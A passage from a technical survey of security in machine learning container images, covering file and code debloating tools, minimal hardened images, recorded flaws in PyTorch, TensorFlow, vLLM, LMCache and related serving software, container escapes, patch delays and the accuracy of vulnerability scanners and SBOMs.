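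If a job never opens a file, an attacker who can only send input to that job will have trouble exploiting a flaw in the file. The CVEs removed by deleting unused files were therefore mostly harder to reach, and those that remained are more likely to matter. Deletion is more useful against an intruder who has already broken into the container, because it removes shells, download tools and interpreters that could be used to extend the attack.

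A reduced container can also fail on work that the log did not cover. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that machine learning containers normally do one thing, so a log of training is enough for a training container. Relying on such a log is reasonable for a fixed job on known data, but riskier for a public service, where an unusual request might need a file that no test request opened.

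### Large libraries with few recorded flaws

Machine learning packages made up 53% to 97% of the containers' size. The 30 packages with the most unused data were all machine learning packages, and 27 of them were for GPUs. cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library, takes up about 1.55 GB, but in several containers the job used little more of it than a 155 KB file that passes calls to the rest of the library. Most of the CVEs, however, were in operating system packages.

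Zhang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Machine learning packages may be more secure, or researchers may have examined them less thoroughly. The experiment cannot show which is right, but one of its tables supports the second explanation. It lists 218 CVEs for NVIDIA's build of TensorFlow 2.6.0, 1 for PyTorch 1.12.1, and 6 in total for SciPy, Horovod, ONNX and Transformers. TensorFlow and PyTorch do similar work and are both written largely in C++ and Python, so the gap between them probably reflects how people look for and report flaws at least as much as the quality of the code.

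Training images are still large. In *ML in a Box*, Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) tried to build images from 1,803 Dockerfiles in machine learning projects that were active in early 2024. Only 739 builds succeeded. The median size was 17.25 GB for training images, 7.93 GB for interactive work environments and 1.72 GB for images that serve models. The largest image was 125 GB. The failed builds might have produced larger or smaller images, so these medians are rough.

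In these newer images, the base image accounted for only 16% to 21% of the total size. The rest came from the projects' own layers, mainly from commands that installed software. Jebari and colleagues did not count vulnerabilities, but if operating system packages still have most of the known CVEs, many of an image's recorded flaws come from the base. A team that wants fewer CVEs would then have to trim a different part of the image than a team that wants faster downloads.

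### Removing code from inside the libraries

Cimplifier keeps any file the job opens, even if the job uses very little of it. This is a serious limitation for machine learning, where PyTorch's main GPU library alone took up about 1.25 GB in the 2022 experiment. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, therefore removed unused code from within the libraries.

The GPU code was the hard part because NVIDIA does not document its file format. Before the CPU can first launch a routine on the GPU, the program must look it up by name through NVIDIA's driver, which it does only once per routine. The researchers' tool, Negativa-ML, records these names while the job runs. It then finds the compiled blocks that contain the routines, keeps those that fit the machine's GPU, and overwrites the other blocks with zeros. Some GPU routines launch others without involving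 the CPU, so the tool does not record the names of the routines they launch. The compiler puts those routines in the same block as the ones that launch them, so keeping the whole block preserves both.

Zhang and Ali-Eldin tested the tool Negativa-ML on ten jobs that used PyTorch, TensorFlow, Transformers and vLLM. It removed 66% to 75% of the GPU code and 46% to 72% of the CPU code, which shrank the libraries by 40% to 55% overall. For example, vLLM needed 3.9 GB of libraries to run the language model Llama 2, and the tool removed 48% of that. The jobs still produced essentially the same results.

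More than 80% of the removed GPU blocks were for the wrong hardware. One PyTorch library contained code for six GPU architectures, though any one machine normally needs only one. This duplication helps explain why machine learning packages can be so large and have so few CVEs, since compiling a routine six times makes the file bigger without adding six times as many mistakes. Removing these blocks probably improves security only slightly, because a GPU can load only code for its own architecture, so the blocks were already useless to most attackers. The researchers did not measure whether the removal affected vulnerabilities.

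The jobs tested also had more CPU code in common than GPU code. The sets of CPU functions that two jobs used in PyTorch's main library had overlaps of 0.73 to 0.96, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.06 to 0.42 for GPU routines. A library trimmed for one model could therefore easily lack GPU routines that another model needs. Publishers could more safely drop support for unneeded GPUs, because which GPUs are needed does not depend on the job.

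*MergeShuffle* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026) improved the last step, rebuilding a library from the parts worth keeping. Its tool fills unused code with an instruction that normally stops the program if it runs. The tool then packs the remaining pieces together in the file and adds entries that make the operating system load each piece at its old memory address, so references from the rest of the program still work. Seven PyTorch libraries shrank to about 40% of their original size. A short job that used a trained model ran in 68% of the original time from a cold start, while a training job hardly got faster.

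*MergeShuffle* also includes a test against deliberate tampering. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor hidden in XZ, a compression library installed on most Linux systems. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. Zhang and Ali-Eldin set up a server with the compromised library, recorded which code an ordinary login used, and rebuilt the library from that record. This disabled the backdoor without breaking ordinary logins.

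This result is encouraging because the method does not need a vulnerability record. But it is one case, and it worked because an ordinary login did not run code that the backdoor needed. If malicious code ran every time a library loaded, for example to steal passwords, the tool would record it as used and keep it. The method also deletes legitimate code that the test did not use, such as code that handles a rare error.

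File removal has been unreliable outside machine learning too. In *The Cure is in the Cause*, Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2023) ran Cimplifier and SlimToolKit (formerly DockerSlim) on the 20 most-downloaded application images on Docker Hub. Cimplifier produced a working container for only 7 images and SlimToolKit for 8. Both tools start recording after the container has started, so they miss files loaded during startup. The researchers name CUDA libraries in machine learning containers as a common example. SlimToolKit also saved changes made during the test, and in one case it left test data in a reduced database image, which could expose private information if the owner published the image.

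The same team built a replacement, BAFFS, which records file use in the container's file system, and it worked on all 20 images. It still needs test jobs that cover everything the container will have to do.

### Minimal images

Developers can build a minimal image without recording which files a program uses. They start with an almost empty image and add only the packages the program requires. They often do this with a multi-stage build, which PyTorch's own build file uses to leave most build tools out of the final image. This method keeps whole packages, so unused code inside PyTorch or cuDNN remains, but it carries less risk of losing a file that the program needs only occasionally.

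Several companies publish such images, often labelled "hardened". Docker has a catalogue of them, and Red Hat's smallest base image, UBI Micro, leaves out the package manager. The most detailed description comes from Chainguard, which specialises in minimal images. *Beyond Zero*, a conference talk by three of its employees, describes the company's PyTorch image (Fernandez, Hegde and Smyth, 2024).

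Chainguard counted 1 critical CVE, 5 high, 40 medium and more than 50 low in the official PyTorch image, and none in its own. It said its image was half the size, with about 75 packages compared with 200 in the official one, and about 400 executable programs compared with 1,400. The production version has no shell, development utilities or diagnostic tools. Chainguard said it rebuilt its images every night, whereas the PyTorch project made a new release about every five weeks.

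The package and size figures are plausible, since leaving software out reduces both. The count of zero vulnerabilities should be read more cautiously, because it means that a scanner matched no known vulnerability on the day of the scan, and Chainguard issues the security advisories for its own packages. A supplier's advisories can affect scan results, as the differences between Linux distributions on Docker Hub suggest. Fernandez and colleagues did not say which scanner they used. Independent tests of hardened machine learning images are hard to find, so there is little evidence on whether the count stays at zero between rebuilds or whether fewer attacks on these images succeed.

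The 2022 experiment suggests that this approach targets the right packages. Most recorded CVEs were in general operating system software, which a vendor can omit or update without changing PyTorch. GPU software is harder to improve because a vendor can choose which CUDA packages to include but cannot recompile closed-source libraries such as cuDNN. Even an image with carefully chosen CUDA packages will therefore be large.

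Teams can make some of the same savings without a vendor. Jebari and colleagues examined 377 changes to Dockerfiles in 29 projects and found 40 that made machine learning images smaller or faster to build without changing what they did. The most common change, with eight cases, replaced one combined image with separate images for CPUs and GPUs, so a server without a GPU no longer needs CUDA. Other projects moved datasets or model weights out of the image and loaded them at startup, so the image's digest no longer covers those files.

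Minimal images are harder to debug. If a training job hangs, an engineer cannot open a command line inside a container that has no shell. Chainguard offers a second version of its image with development tools, but a team that runs this version in production brings back much of the software that the minimal version leaves out. It is safer to use the larger version for development and attach temporary tools to a production container only when something breaks.

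Customers also become dependent on the vendor. Fernandez and colleagues said that PyTorch's components are so tightly coupled that even the choice of compiler matters, and that matching the components' versions was one of the hardest parts of the work. A customer who lacks that expertise has to wait for the vendor to rebuild the image after each PyTorch release. Leaving the vendor could mean moving to another operating system base and retesting every GPU library.

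A scanner may also report few flaws in a minimal image because it cannot recognise what the image contains. In *ORCA*, Bufalino, Blaise and Secci (2025) took an official Python image and deleted the file in which the operating system records its installed packages, but left the packages in place. The number of vulnerabilities reported fell from 1,164 to 6 with Trivy and from 722 to 6 with Google's scanner. Amazon's scanner did not scan the image, and its interface showed no error. Microsoft's scanner was unaffected, as was Syft when set to read every layer.

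These were images the researchers deliberately altered, not vendors' products, and a well-made minimal image can keep its package records. But Bufalino and colleagues also examined 600 popular images and found that roughly 10% had no operating system package records in any layer. In some cases this is legitimate, because the image contains only a single program.

The number of packages a scanner lists is a useful check on a low vulnerability count. In the Python experiment, Trivy's package count fell from 441 to 11 along with the vulnerabilities, which would alert anyone who knew roughly what the image contained. Chainguard says it supplies an SBOM with its PyTorch image, so a customer can compare that list with the scanner's before believing a count of zero vulnerabilities.

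## Recorded flaws in machine learning libraries and the GPU software around them

Scanners depend on recorded flaws, and some machine learning libraries have far more of these records than others. By January 2023, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records, listed 407 flaws for TensorFlow and 1 for PyTorch. Lai, Chen and colleagues reported these figures in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), then looked for flaws that had never received a CVE.

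### Flaws without a CVE

When developers fix an open-source library, the project's public history records the change and a note about its purpose. Lai and colleagues searched the histories of five libraries for words such as "overflow", "crash" and "malicious". Two of the researchers then read and classified the matches, and the team kept 3,049 flaws.

| Library | Flaws found in its history | CVEs in the NVD, January 2023 |
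|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV (image processing) | 563 | 35 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe (an older neural network library) | 70 | 0 |
| Keras (a library for building neural networks) | 45 | 0 |

The NVD had 407 times as many records for TensorFlow as for PyTorch, but the search found only ten times as many flaws in TensorFlow, which has about one and a half times as much code. The tenfold gap is probably too large, because the researchers tuned their search words on TensorFlow's security advisories, which made them more likely to recognise flaws described in TensorFlow's style. None of the other four projects published official advisories. The number of CVEs for a library therefore depends heavily on whether its maintainers publish them, which helps explain the low CVE counts of machine learning packages in image scans.

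*Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, used a similar method on seven libraries and found 683 flaws in changes made up to September 2021. TensorFlow had 250 of them, the array library NumPy 149 and PyTorch 75. The study lists only 36 CVEs, all for TensorFlow. A third of the flaws were mistakes in handling memory, such as failing to release it, and 29% were numerical, mostly integers too large for the space reserved for them. About 77% crashed the program or used up its memory or other resources, and another 22% gave unexpected results.

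Neither total measures how many ways a library can be attacked. For example, the 683 flaws include 64 memory leaks in NumPy and nine cases in which pandas, a library for tables, mishandled dates outside the range it can store. A leak is a security problem only if an outsider can trigger it often enough to exhaust the machine's memory. Most of these flaws probably had no CVE because nobody considered them a security matter, and that judgement was often reasonable.

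Lai and colleagues attribute about 30% of the flaws they studied to poor control of resources such as memory, and about a quarter to unchecked input. Among flaws specific to deep learning, 97% came from missing checks on tensors (the arrays of numbers that neural networks process) or on settings such as batch size. About 42% of the fixes changed fewer than ten lines of code, and 90% changed fewer than 100, so writing a fix is probably rarely the slowest step in getting it to users.

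Both studies are now history. Their data end before the first release of vLLM, and neither covers Transformers.

### Model files that can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple interpreter built into Python. Some instructions supply values, some name a function to import, and others call that function with the values. The format includes function calls because Python can rebuild some objects only by running code. But it does not limit which functions a file may name, so loading a file can run operating system commands. Inspecting the loaded object does not prevent this, because the code has already run.

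PyTorch added a restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, in 2022. In this mode, PyTorch's own interpreter accepts only a short list of functions and types needed to rebuild tensors and stops with an error at anything else. Users had to turn the mode on until PyTorch 2.6.0 made it the default in January 2025.

In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in the restricted mode for loading model files. In versions up to 2.5.1, a specially made file could run code even with the mode turned on, so users who had followed the advice to use it were still exposed to the attack it was meant to stop. Version 2.6.0 had already fixed the flaw, but an image pinned to PyTorch 2.5.1 still has it. An attacker has to get the program to load a malicious file, so the danger depends on where the image's model files come from.

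Hugging Face's safetensors format does without pickle's interpreter. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file holds the tensors' numbers. No part of the file can name a function to call. A program that reads the format could still have a memory error, but an attacker would have to find one, whereas pickle allows code execution by design. By August 2026, PyTorch's website listed safetensors among the projects of the PyTorch Foundation, alongside vLLM.

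The format protects only the weights, not the Python files that come with some models. Developers write these files when Transformers does not yet include the model's design, and the `trust_remote_code` option lets Transformers run them. Enabling it can have the same effect as loading a hostile pickle file, because the model's publisher chooses code that runs on the user's machine. A user who needs the option can limit the risk by reading the code and pinning the repository to an exact revision.

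The option to run code from a model's repository is documented, so it has no CVE and a scanner will not warn about it. Flaws that let code run without the user's agreement do get CVEs. Three from 2024 (CVE-2024-11392 to CVE-2024-11394) describe unsafe loading in parts of Transformers that handle particular models. CVE-2025-66448 affects vLLM before version 0.11.1, which could run code from a model's repository even if the user had refused to trust it. Operators therefore cannot rely entirely on leaving the option off, especially in an old image.

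### Memory errors in compiled operators

PyTorch and TensorFlow do most of their arithmetic in operators, which are compiled C++ routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices. Python checks every access to its own lists, but C++ normally lets an operator read or write at whatever memory address it computes, so the operator's author has to add the checks.

A missing check for integer overflow can let an operator corrupt memory. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A tensor with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns has 2.5 billion elements, so a program that stores this number in 32 bits typically gets −1,794,967,296. If the operator uses the wrong number to reserve memory or to check a boundary, it may write outside the memory it reserved. This usually crashes the program, but in the worst case, an attacker who controls what the operator writes can make the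 program run other code.

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues found 63 integer overflows in TensorFlow, where developers often used 32-bit integers. Developers usually fixed them by switching to 64-bit integers or adding a check. In another TensorFlow flaw, an operator was meant to accept −1 as a special value for one setting, but its check also accepted every lower number. An attacker could use such a number to read or write outside the intended memory.

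To exploit a flaw like this, an attacker must influence the shape of a tensor or a setting of the operator. Someone who can supply a whole model has much more control over both than someone who sends text to a chatbot, because the chatbot's server turns the text into tensors itself. This is one reason a long list of TensorFlow CVEs may matter little to a service that runs one trusted model.

Programs that accept images or tensors from outside are more exposed. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes CVE-2026-116177, a flaw in how vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24 supported Nemotron-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. Anyone who could reach a vLLM server could use the flaw to exhaust the server's memory.

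A more serious case, in November 2026, involved llama.cpp, a C++ program for running language models on ordinary computers. According to Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026), the server component that splits a model across several machines skipped a boundary check when it received an empty tensor. An attacker could use this to crash the server or run code on it without logging in. Faisal rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) rates it 9.3, probably because the two pages use different versions of the scoring system. The component is optional, so many copies of llama.cpp never run it.

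### Services that trust any sender

Large models often run on several machines at once, so serving programs open network ports through which their own processes exchange messages. Developers often assume that nobody else can reach these ports and do not check who sent the messages. If the program also unpacks them with Python's pickle module, anyone who can connect to the port can run code on the machine.

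vLLM had this flaw in 2025. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting py3.10-vllm-cuda-12.6 package* (2025) describes CVE-2025-32444, in which vLLM used pickle over an unsecured connection when it worked with Mooncake, a system for moving cached data between machines. Version 0.8.5 fixed it.

Another vLLM flaw from that year, CVE-2025-47277, is hard to attribute to a single project. vLLM let operators set a private network address for one of its services and passed the address to PyTorch. According to OSV's *PYSEC 2026 567* (2026), PyTorch listened on every network the machine was connected to, whatever address it received. vLLM's developers reported this to PyTorch's maintainers, who replied that the behaviour was intentional. vLLM then added a workaround, and the record lists vLLM as the affected package. A scanner would therefore flag an old copy of vLLM but not another program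 that relied on PyTorch in the same way. Three parties had found the problem independently, which suggests that it was not hard to find.

The notes for vLLM 0.9.2, as copied on SourceForge, list a ban on importing pickle while the program runs. The ban did not cover separate projects that work with vLLM, such as LMCache, which speeds up language model servers by storing and reusing intermediate results. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192 on October 7, 2026, when no fixed version existed.

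The flaw affects LMCache when it runs as a separate server for several vLLM processes. The server accepts messages without a login and unpacks one type with pickle before checking what kind of message it has received. An attacker can therefore send a single message to run code with the server's privileges, which were root in LMCache's official images.

JFrog's score of 9.8 applies only to servers that other machines can reach. By default the server listens only on its own machine, and LMCache running inside a single vLLM process does not open the port. But the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, made the server listen on every network connection. Operators who copied the example were exposed unless a firewall or similar barrier protected the port.

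A flaw that allowed anyone on the network to run code entered LMCache with version 0.3.9 in October 2025, but it did not appear in vulnerability records for a year. In June 2026, CIRCL's *GHSA-3HH9-752G-5G22* (2026) recorded a different flaw, a weak hash function that an attacker could exploit only from the same machine and with difficulty. Snyk's *lmcache@0.5.4* also listed the weak hash, with a low severity, before JFrog disclosed the more serious flaw. A team that looked up LMCache in September would have found only the minor one.

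OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) shows that a fix, version 0.5.6, was available by October 16. That version replaced pickle with a format that allows only listed types of data, made the example deployments listen on the local machine, and stopped the containers running as root. The last two changes also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user had filed six more reports against LMCache, alleging among other things that outsiders could read other customers' cached data. According to The Hacker News, the maintainers had not confirmed any of them.

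Other serving programs had similar flaws. *CVE-2026-76850* describes one in LMDeploy, whose developers replaced pickle with JSON, a plain text format, in version 0.16.0. LMDeploy required no access key unless the operator set one. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) describes unsafe unpacking of data in LightLLM, also rated critical. Between September 14 and November 26, 2026, critical records appeared for LightLLM, LMCache and llama.cpp. This could mean that serving programs are less secure than older libraries, or that researchers have started to examine them. The records alone are not enough to tell which.

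A service that accepts connections only from its own machine can still be attacked through a web browser. Ray, a program for spreading Python work over many machines, was designed to block browser requests by checking how each browser identified itself. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that attackers could get past this check in Firefox and Safari. If a developer running Ray visited a malicious website, the site could send commands to Ray on the developer's computer. Ray's developers disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-62593, in November 2025 and fixed it in version 2.52.0. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

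Evidence of attacks is more useful for setting priorities than a severity score. The Ray flaw scored 9.4, close to the score of the llama.cpp flaw, which was not on CISA's list of exploited flaws the day it was disclosed. But absence from the list is weak evidence of safety, especially for a new flaw. JFrog's advisory on LMCache, for example, gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked their server.

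### From the container to the host

Code that runs as root in a container still has to get past the container's isolation to control the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit has to work across that boundary. From the host, it adds the graphics driver's files and devices to each GPU container. It runs with high privileges while handling an image that may come from an untrusted source.

In September 2024, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its Container Toolkit that researchers at the security company Wiz had found. The toolkit checked something in the container and used it a moment later, and a hostile image could exploit the delay to gain access to the host's files. Version 1.16.2 only partly fixed the flaw. NVIDIA published a second record, CVE-2025-23359, in February 2025 and completed the fix in version 1.17.4.

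Wiz found another container escape in 2025, CVE-2025-23266, which NVIDIA disclosed that July. A helper program that the toolkit ran on the host applied a setting supplied by the image, so a malicious image could run code on the host with elevated privileges. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. These escapes are most dangerous for cloud companies that run different customers' containers on the same GPU machine, because one customer could access the others' data and models.

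The toolkit is on the host, not in the image, so scanning the image will not reveal these flaws, and rebuilding it or removing unused files will not help. The host's operator has to update the toolkit, and a customer who rents GPU time usually cannot check whether the operator has done so. But the attacks require a hostile image, so a host that runs only images from known builders is much less exposed. A company that must run strangers' images can put each customer in a separate virtual machine, which does not share the host's operating system kernel.

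### Why fixes reach images late

A library's fix may come before or after the public learns of the flaw. The table compares the two dates for some of these cases.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Fixed version | Fix compared with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | April 2025 | 2.6.0 | More than two months earlier |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-116177 | October 2026 | 0.25.0 | About two months earlier or more |
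| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | November 26, 2026 | Build b12658 | Two days earlier |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | October 7, 2026 | 0.5.6 | Up to nine days later |

In the first two cases, teams that updated regularly had the fix before they knew about the flaw. Teams that update only after a scanner's warning would have kept the flaw for months longer. The timing of that warning may also depend on which database the scanner uses. OSV's record of CVE-2025-47277 in vLLM, from a collection specific to Python packages, dates from June 2026, although the year in the identifier shows that it was assigned in 2025.

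Once a fix exists, an image's builder still has to make it work with the image's other software. vLLM contains compiled code that calls PyTorch's compiled code, and both need a compatible version of CUDA. According to the release notes in *vLLM v0.20.0*, the move to PyTorch 2.11 is a breaking change, and vLLM's CUDA version generally follows PyTorch's. A team that wants a security fix from a new PyTorch release may therefore also have to update vLLM and CUDA, and sometimes the host's driver. vLLM's developer guide recommends testing PyTorch before each of its official releases, because a problem found later requires either waiting for the next release or using an awkward workaround.

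This dependency is weakening. PyTorch's *LibTorch Stable ABI* (2025) describes a limited set of compiled functions that stay compatible from one PyTorch version to the next. In November 2026, vLLM announced that it had moved its CUDA code to this interface, so users can install a compatible newer PyTorch without rebuilding vLLM, though they still have to test the combination.

vLLM's speed of development adds to the testing. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports that the project accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026, and that users download its images more than 2.5 million times a month. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* alone contains 584 changes. An operator who needs one security fix from such a release gets hundreds of other changes with it, any of which could alter the model's speed or output. This gives cautious teams a good reason to stay on an old version.

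Sometimes the flawed code is a second copy that an ordinary update does not reach. Chainguard's *CGA-c697-gf75-m4jf* concerns a package of LMCache that included aiohttp, a library for web requests. Chainguard had already updated the main copy, but the wheel for Ray contained another, which one part of Ray loaded first. Although Chainguard rebuilds its images every day, it had to wait for someone else's package, and the advisory's status was "pending upstream fix" until Chainguard's version 0.5.3-r0.

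Other flaws have no fixed version to install. Intel released its first image for vLLM on June 26, 2026, according to its *vLLM*. In its notes for that image, Intel warns that vLLM depends on diskcache, a library that stores temporary data on disk, and that diskcache's developers had not released a fix for its CVE-2025-69872. This is another pickle flaw, but an attacker must first be able to write to the folder where diskcache keeps its data. Releasing the image with a warning seems reasonable for a server whose folders outsiders cannot write to, but many companies block any image in which a scan finds a serious flaw. One user who posted a link to the flaw's record, *GHSA-w8v5-vhqr-4h9v*, called it "a bit of a blocker" for people who scan all the time.

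Vendors also rebuild images on their own schedules. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release Notes* lists a separate vLLM image each month, most recently 26.11. For some flaws that remain, NVIDIA publishes a VEX document, a machine-readable statement of whether a known flaw affects the product. If the vendor's analysis is right, the document can save users an unnecessary upgrade, but the flawed code stays in the image.

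## Tests of the tools that inventory an image's software

Scanners identify packages from records that installers leave in the image, so a missing or misread record causes errors in every later step. Several research groups have tested these tools on software whose contents they already knew.

### How a tool lists an image's packages

The tool first unpacks the image's layers and applies them in order to reproduce the files a container would have. It then looks for the databases where package managers record what they have installed. On Debian and Ubuntu, apt relies on a lower-level program called dpkg, which keeps its records in the text file `/var/lib/dpkg/status`. Alpine's package manager, apk, uses `/lib/apk/db/installed`. For each Python package, pip leaves a folder ending in `.dist-info` that contains the package's name, version and requirements. Reading these records is much faster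 than examining thousands of compiled files, but it provides little information about software that no package manager installed.

A package's name and version are often not enough to find its known flaws. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of passwd, a package of password tools. Debian's record for passwd shows that it was built from source code called "shadow". Debian tracks flaws by source name, so a tool that searches only for "passwd" may find nothing. The tool also needs to know the Debian release, because a flaw such as CVE-2023-29383 in shadow affects Debian 11 but not Debian 12.

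The tool then writes the list as an SBOM, usually in one of two formats. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation introduced, has entries for packages, for files and for the relationships between them. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and records similar information as a list of components. Both formats can identify a package by its package URL, a single line of text. This one is for passwd:

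`pkg:deb/debian/passwd@1:4.13%2Bdfsg1-1%2Bb1?arch=i386&distro=bookworm`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `pkg` | Marks the text as a package URL |
| `deb` | Type: a package in Debian's format |
| `debian` | Namespace: the distribution that supplies it |
| `passwd` | Name |
| `1:4.13%2Bdfsg1-1%2Bb1` | Version: 4.13 is the original project's number, and the text after it, in which `%2B` stands for a plus sign, records Debian's own changes. The 1 in front, called the epoch, keeps versions in order if the project changes its numbering |
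| `arch=i386` | Qualifier: the processor type |
| `distro=bookworm` | Qualifier: the release, here Debian 12 |

Finally, a scanner looks up each package in databases of known vulnerabilities and compares the installed version with the first fixed one. Some tools, such as Trivy, do the whole job. Others divide it. For example, Anchore's Syft lists the packages, and its Grype finds the vulnerabilities.

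### Scores on images with known contents

Bufalino and colleagues tested Trivy, Docker Scout, Syft combined with Grype, and services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They chose 20 popular Docker Hub images that come in both Debian and Alpine versions. They took the correct list of packages from the package managers' records and the correct list of flaws from the two distributions' security trackers. They ignored CVEs assigned after 2024 so that slow database updates would not lower a tool's score. The scores below also exclude kernel packages, whose flaws do not affect a container.

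| Tool | Debian: flaws found, of 261 | Debian: false alarms | Alpine: flaws found, of 78 | Alpine: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syft and Grype | 261 | 2 | 19 | 32 |
| Trivy | 261 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Google | 261 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Docker Scout | 198 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Amazon | 63 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

On Debian, the low scores came mostly from wrong or missing package details. Amazon's tool recorded the wrong source for many packages. For example, it listed libelf1 as its own source, but Debian builds it from elfutils. Microsoft's list left out both the source and the Debian release. Docker Scout's misses came partly from its policy of treating some packages as safe when Debian considered their flaws real but not urgent.

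The three perfect scores show that these tools applied Debian's data correctly, but not that the data include every flaw, because the answer key came from Debian's tracker and scanners generally use distributions' data too. Grype and Trivy found the same number of flaws in this test, although they disagreed widely in the scans of 52,895 images. This suggests that their disagreement mostly involves things other than ordinary Debian packages.

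The Alpine results are harder to interpret. Many tools rely on an Alpine database that lists a package only after someone has confirmed that a flaw affects it. The answer key also included packages that might be vulnerable but that nobody had tested, so some of the flaws these tools missed may not be real. The key could also omit real flaws. Alpine's tracker listed none for the download program wget in Alpine 3.20, while Debian's listed two for a similar version. Grype found the most flaws on Alpine, but most of its findings there were false alarms because its general method of matching product names works poorly with Alpine's version numbers. A low count for an Alpine image is therefore weak evidence that the image is safer than its Debian version.

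Bufalino and colleagues also built an image with records for all 63,461 packages in Debian 12. Syft, Trivy and Google's tool counted them correctly. Docker Scout reported 82,619 because it added a second entry whenever a package and its source package had different names. Microsoft's tool reported 69,006 because it read every layer separately instead of only the combined result. In the same test, Grype and Trivy listed each flaw once for every package built from the affected source package, about seven times on average, so a raw total can be several times the number of distinct flaws.

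Kernel packages distort totals even more. On the 20 Debian images, Trivy reported 1,747 distinct CVEs at first and 263 after the researchers removed eight entries for kernel packages. Grype reported 263 both times, so the two tools would have seemed to disagree by a factor of more than six even though they agreed on every other package.

### When one tool reads another's list

An SBOM is most useful when the customer has no access to the source code. The supplier may produce the list with one tool and the customer may check it with another, so both tools must interpret it the same way.

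None of the tools produced package URLs that fully followed the specification. Amazon's tool used the type `dpkg`, which no other tool recognised, instead of `deb`. Trivy moved the epoch out of the version and into a qualifier that the specification does not allow for Debian packages. Docker Scout used its own qualifiers for the operating system.

The tools also look for information in different places. The researchers tested which fields mattered by editing one part of a package URL at a time and checking whether the number of reported flaws changed. Changing the qualifiers made no difference with Trivy, which instead read an optional SPDX field where it writes text such as "built package from: util-linux 2.38.1-5+deb12u3". Trivy also needed an entry naming the operating system and found no flaws without one. Grype took the version from a separate SPDX field and ignored the one in the package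 URL. Docker Scout could not read a list unless every package had an optional field stating its purpose.

Bufalino and colleagues then gave each tool's SBOMs to the other scanners. Many combinations found no vulnerabilities, and mismatched tools always found fewer than a tool reading its own SBOM or one from its partner. They call this "SBOM confusion". Two incompatible tools are enough to cause it, even without an attacker. An empty report is especially dangerous because it looks the same as a report on an image with no known flaws.

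Their remedy is sbomvert, a program that rewrites one tool's SPDX file in the form another requires. After translation, many combinations found nearly as many flaws as the original pair of tools. Sbomvert cannot restore information that the first tool never recorded. Microsoft's lists did not name the distribution, so they still produced low counts. The researchers tested only SPDX, and CycloneDX files may cause fewer problems or different ones.

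Some of these faults may no longer exist, because the study used older releases, including Trivy 0.50.2. A team can check its own tools by scanning an image directly, then scanning the image's SBOM and comparing the results. A customer who has only the SBOM cannot do this, but can ask which tool produced it and use a matching scanner.

### Libraries hidden inside Python wheels

Even a tool that reads every record correctly will miss software that has no record. In machine learning, the missed software is often phantom dependencies, the compiled libraries that builders copy into wheels. pip installs a wheel by unpacking it, without compiling anything, so the builder has to supply the compiled parts. A wheel meant for many versions of Linux can rely on only a few system libraries, so the builder must copy in any others it needs.

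A tool called auditwheel finds the libraries that a package's compiled code needs, copies them from the machine that built the wheel, and adjusts the code to use the copies. Python's metadata has no standard field for recording these copied libraries. Larson, in *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, traces the term "phantom dependency" to a 2023 report by the security company Endor Labs.

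Larson (2025) found in *PEP 770* that the wheel for Pillow, an image-processing package, contained 16 libraries copied in by auditwheel, including ones for JPEG, PNG and WebP images. Syft and Grype detected none of them. In 2023, attackers were exploiting CVE-2023-4863, a flaw in the WebP library that could also be reached through Pillow. Updating Debian's copy of the library would not have fixed the copy inside Pillow, and a scanner that listed only "Pillow" might have given no warning.

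Among the 5,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI, 212 contained libraries that auditwheel had copied. Larson calls this a lower bound because the search looked only for the folder name that auditwheel uses. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) searched the top 100,000 packages and found copied libraries in 1,878, or about 2%. The share rises to 28% when packages that depend on those 1,878 are included, so most affected projects get phantom dependencies through another package.

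A library's name and version do not show whether it is vulnerable, because auditwheel may copy an old version that a Linux distribution has already patched. Of 70 packages that contained the text-matching library PCRE2, a check of the version number alone flagged 61 as having a particular flaw, but only two had it. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the same check flagged 179 of 241 packages, and 102 had the flaw.

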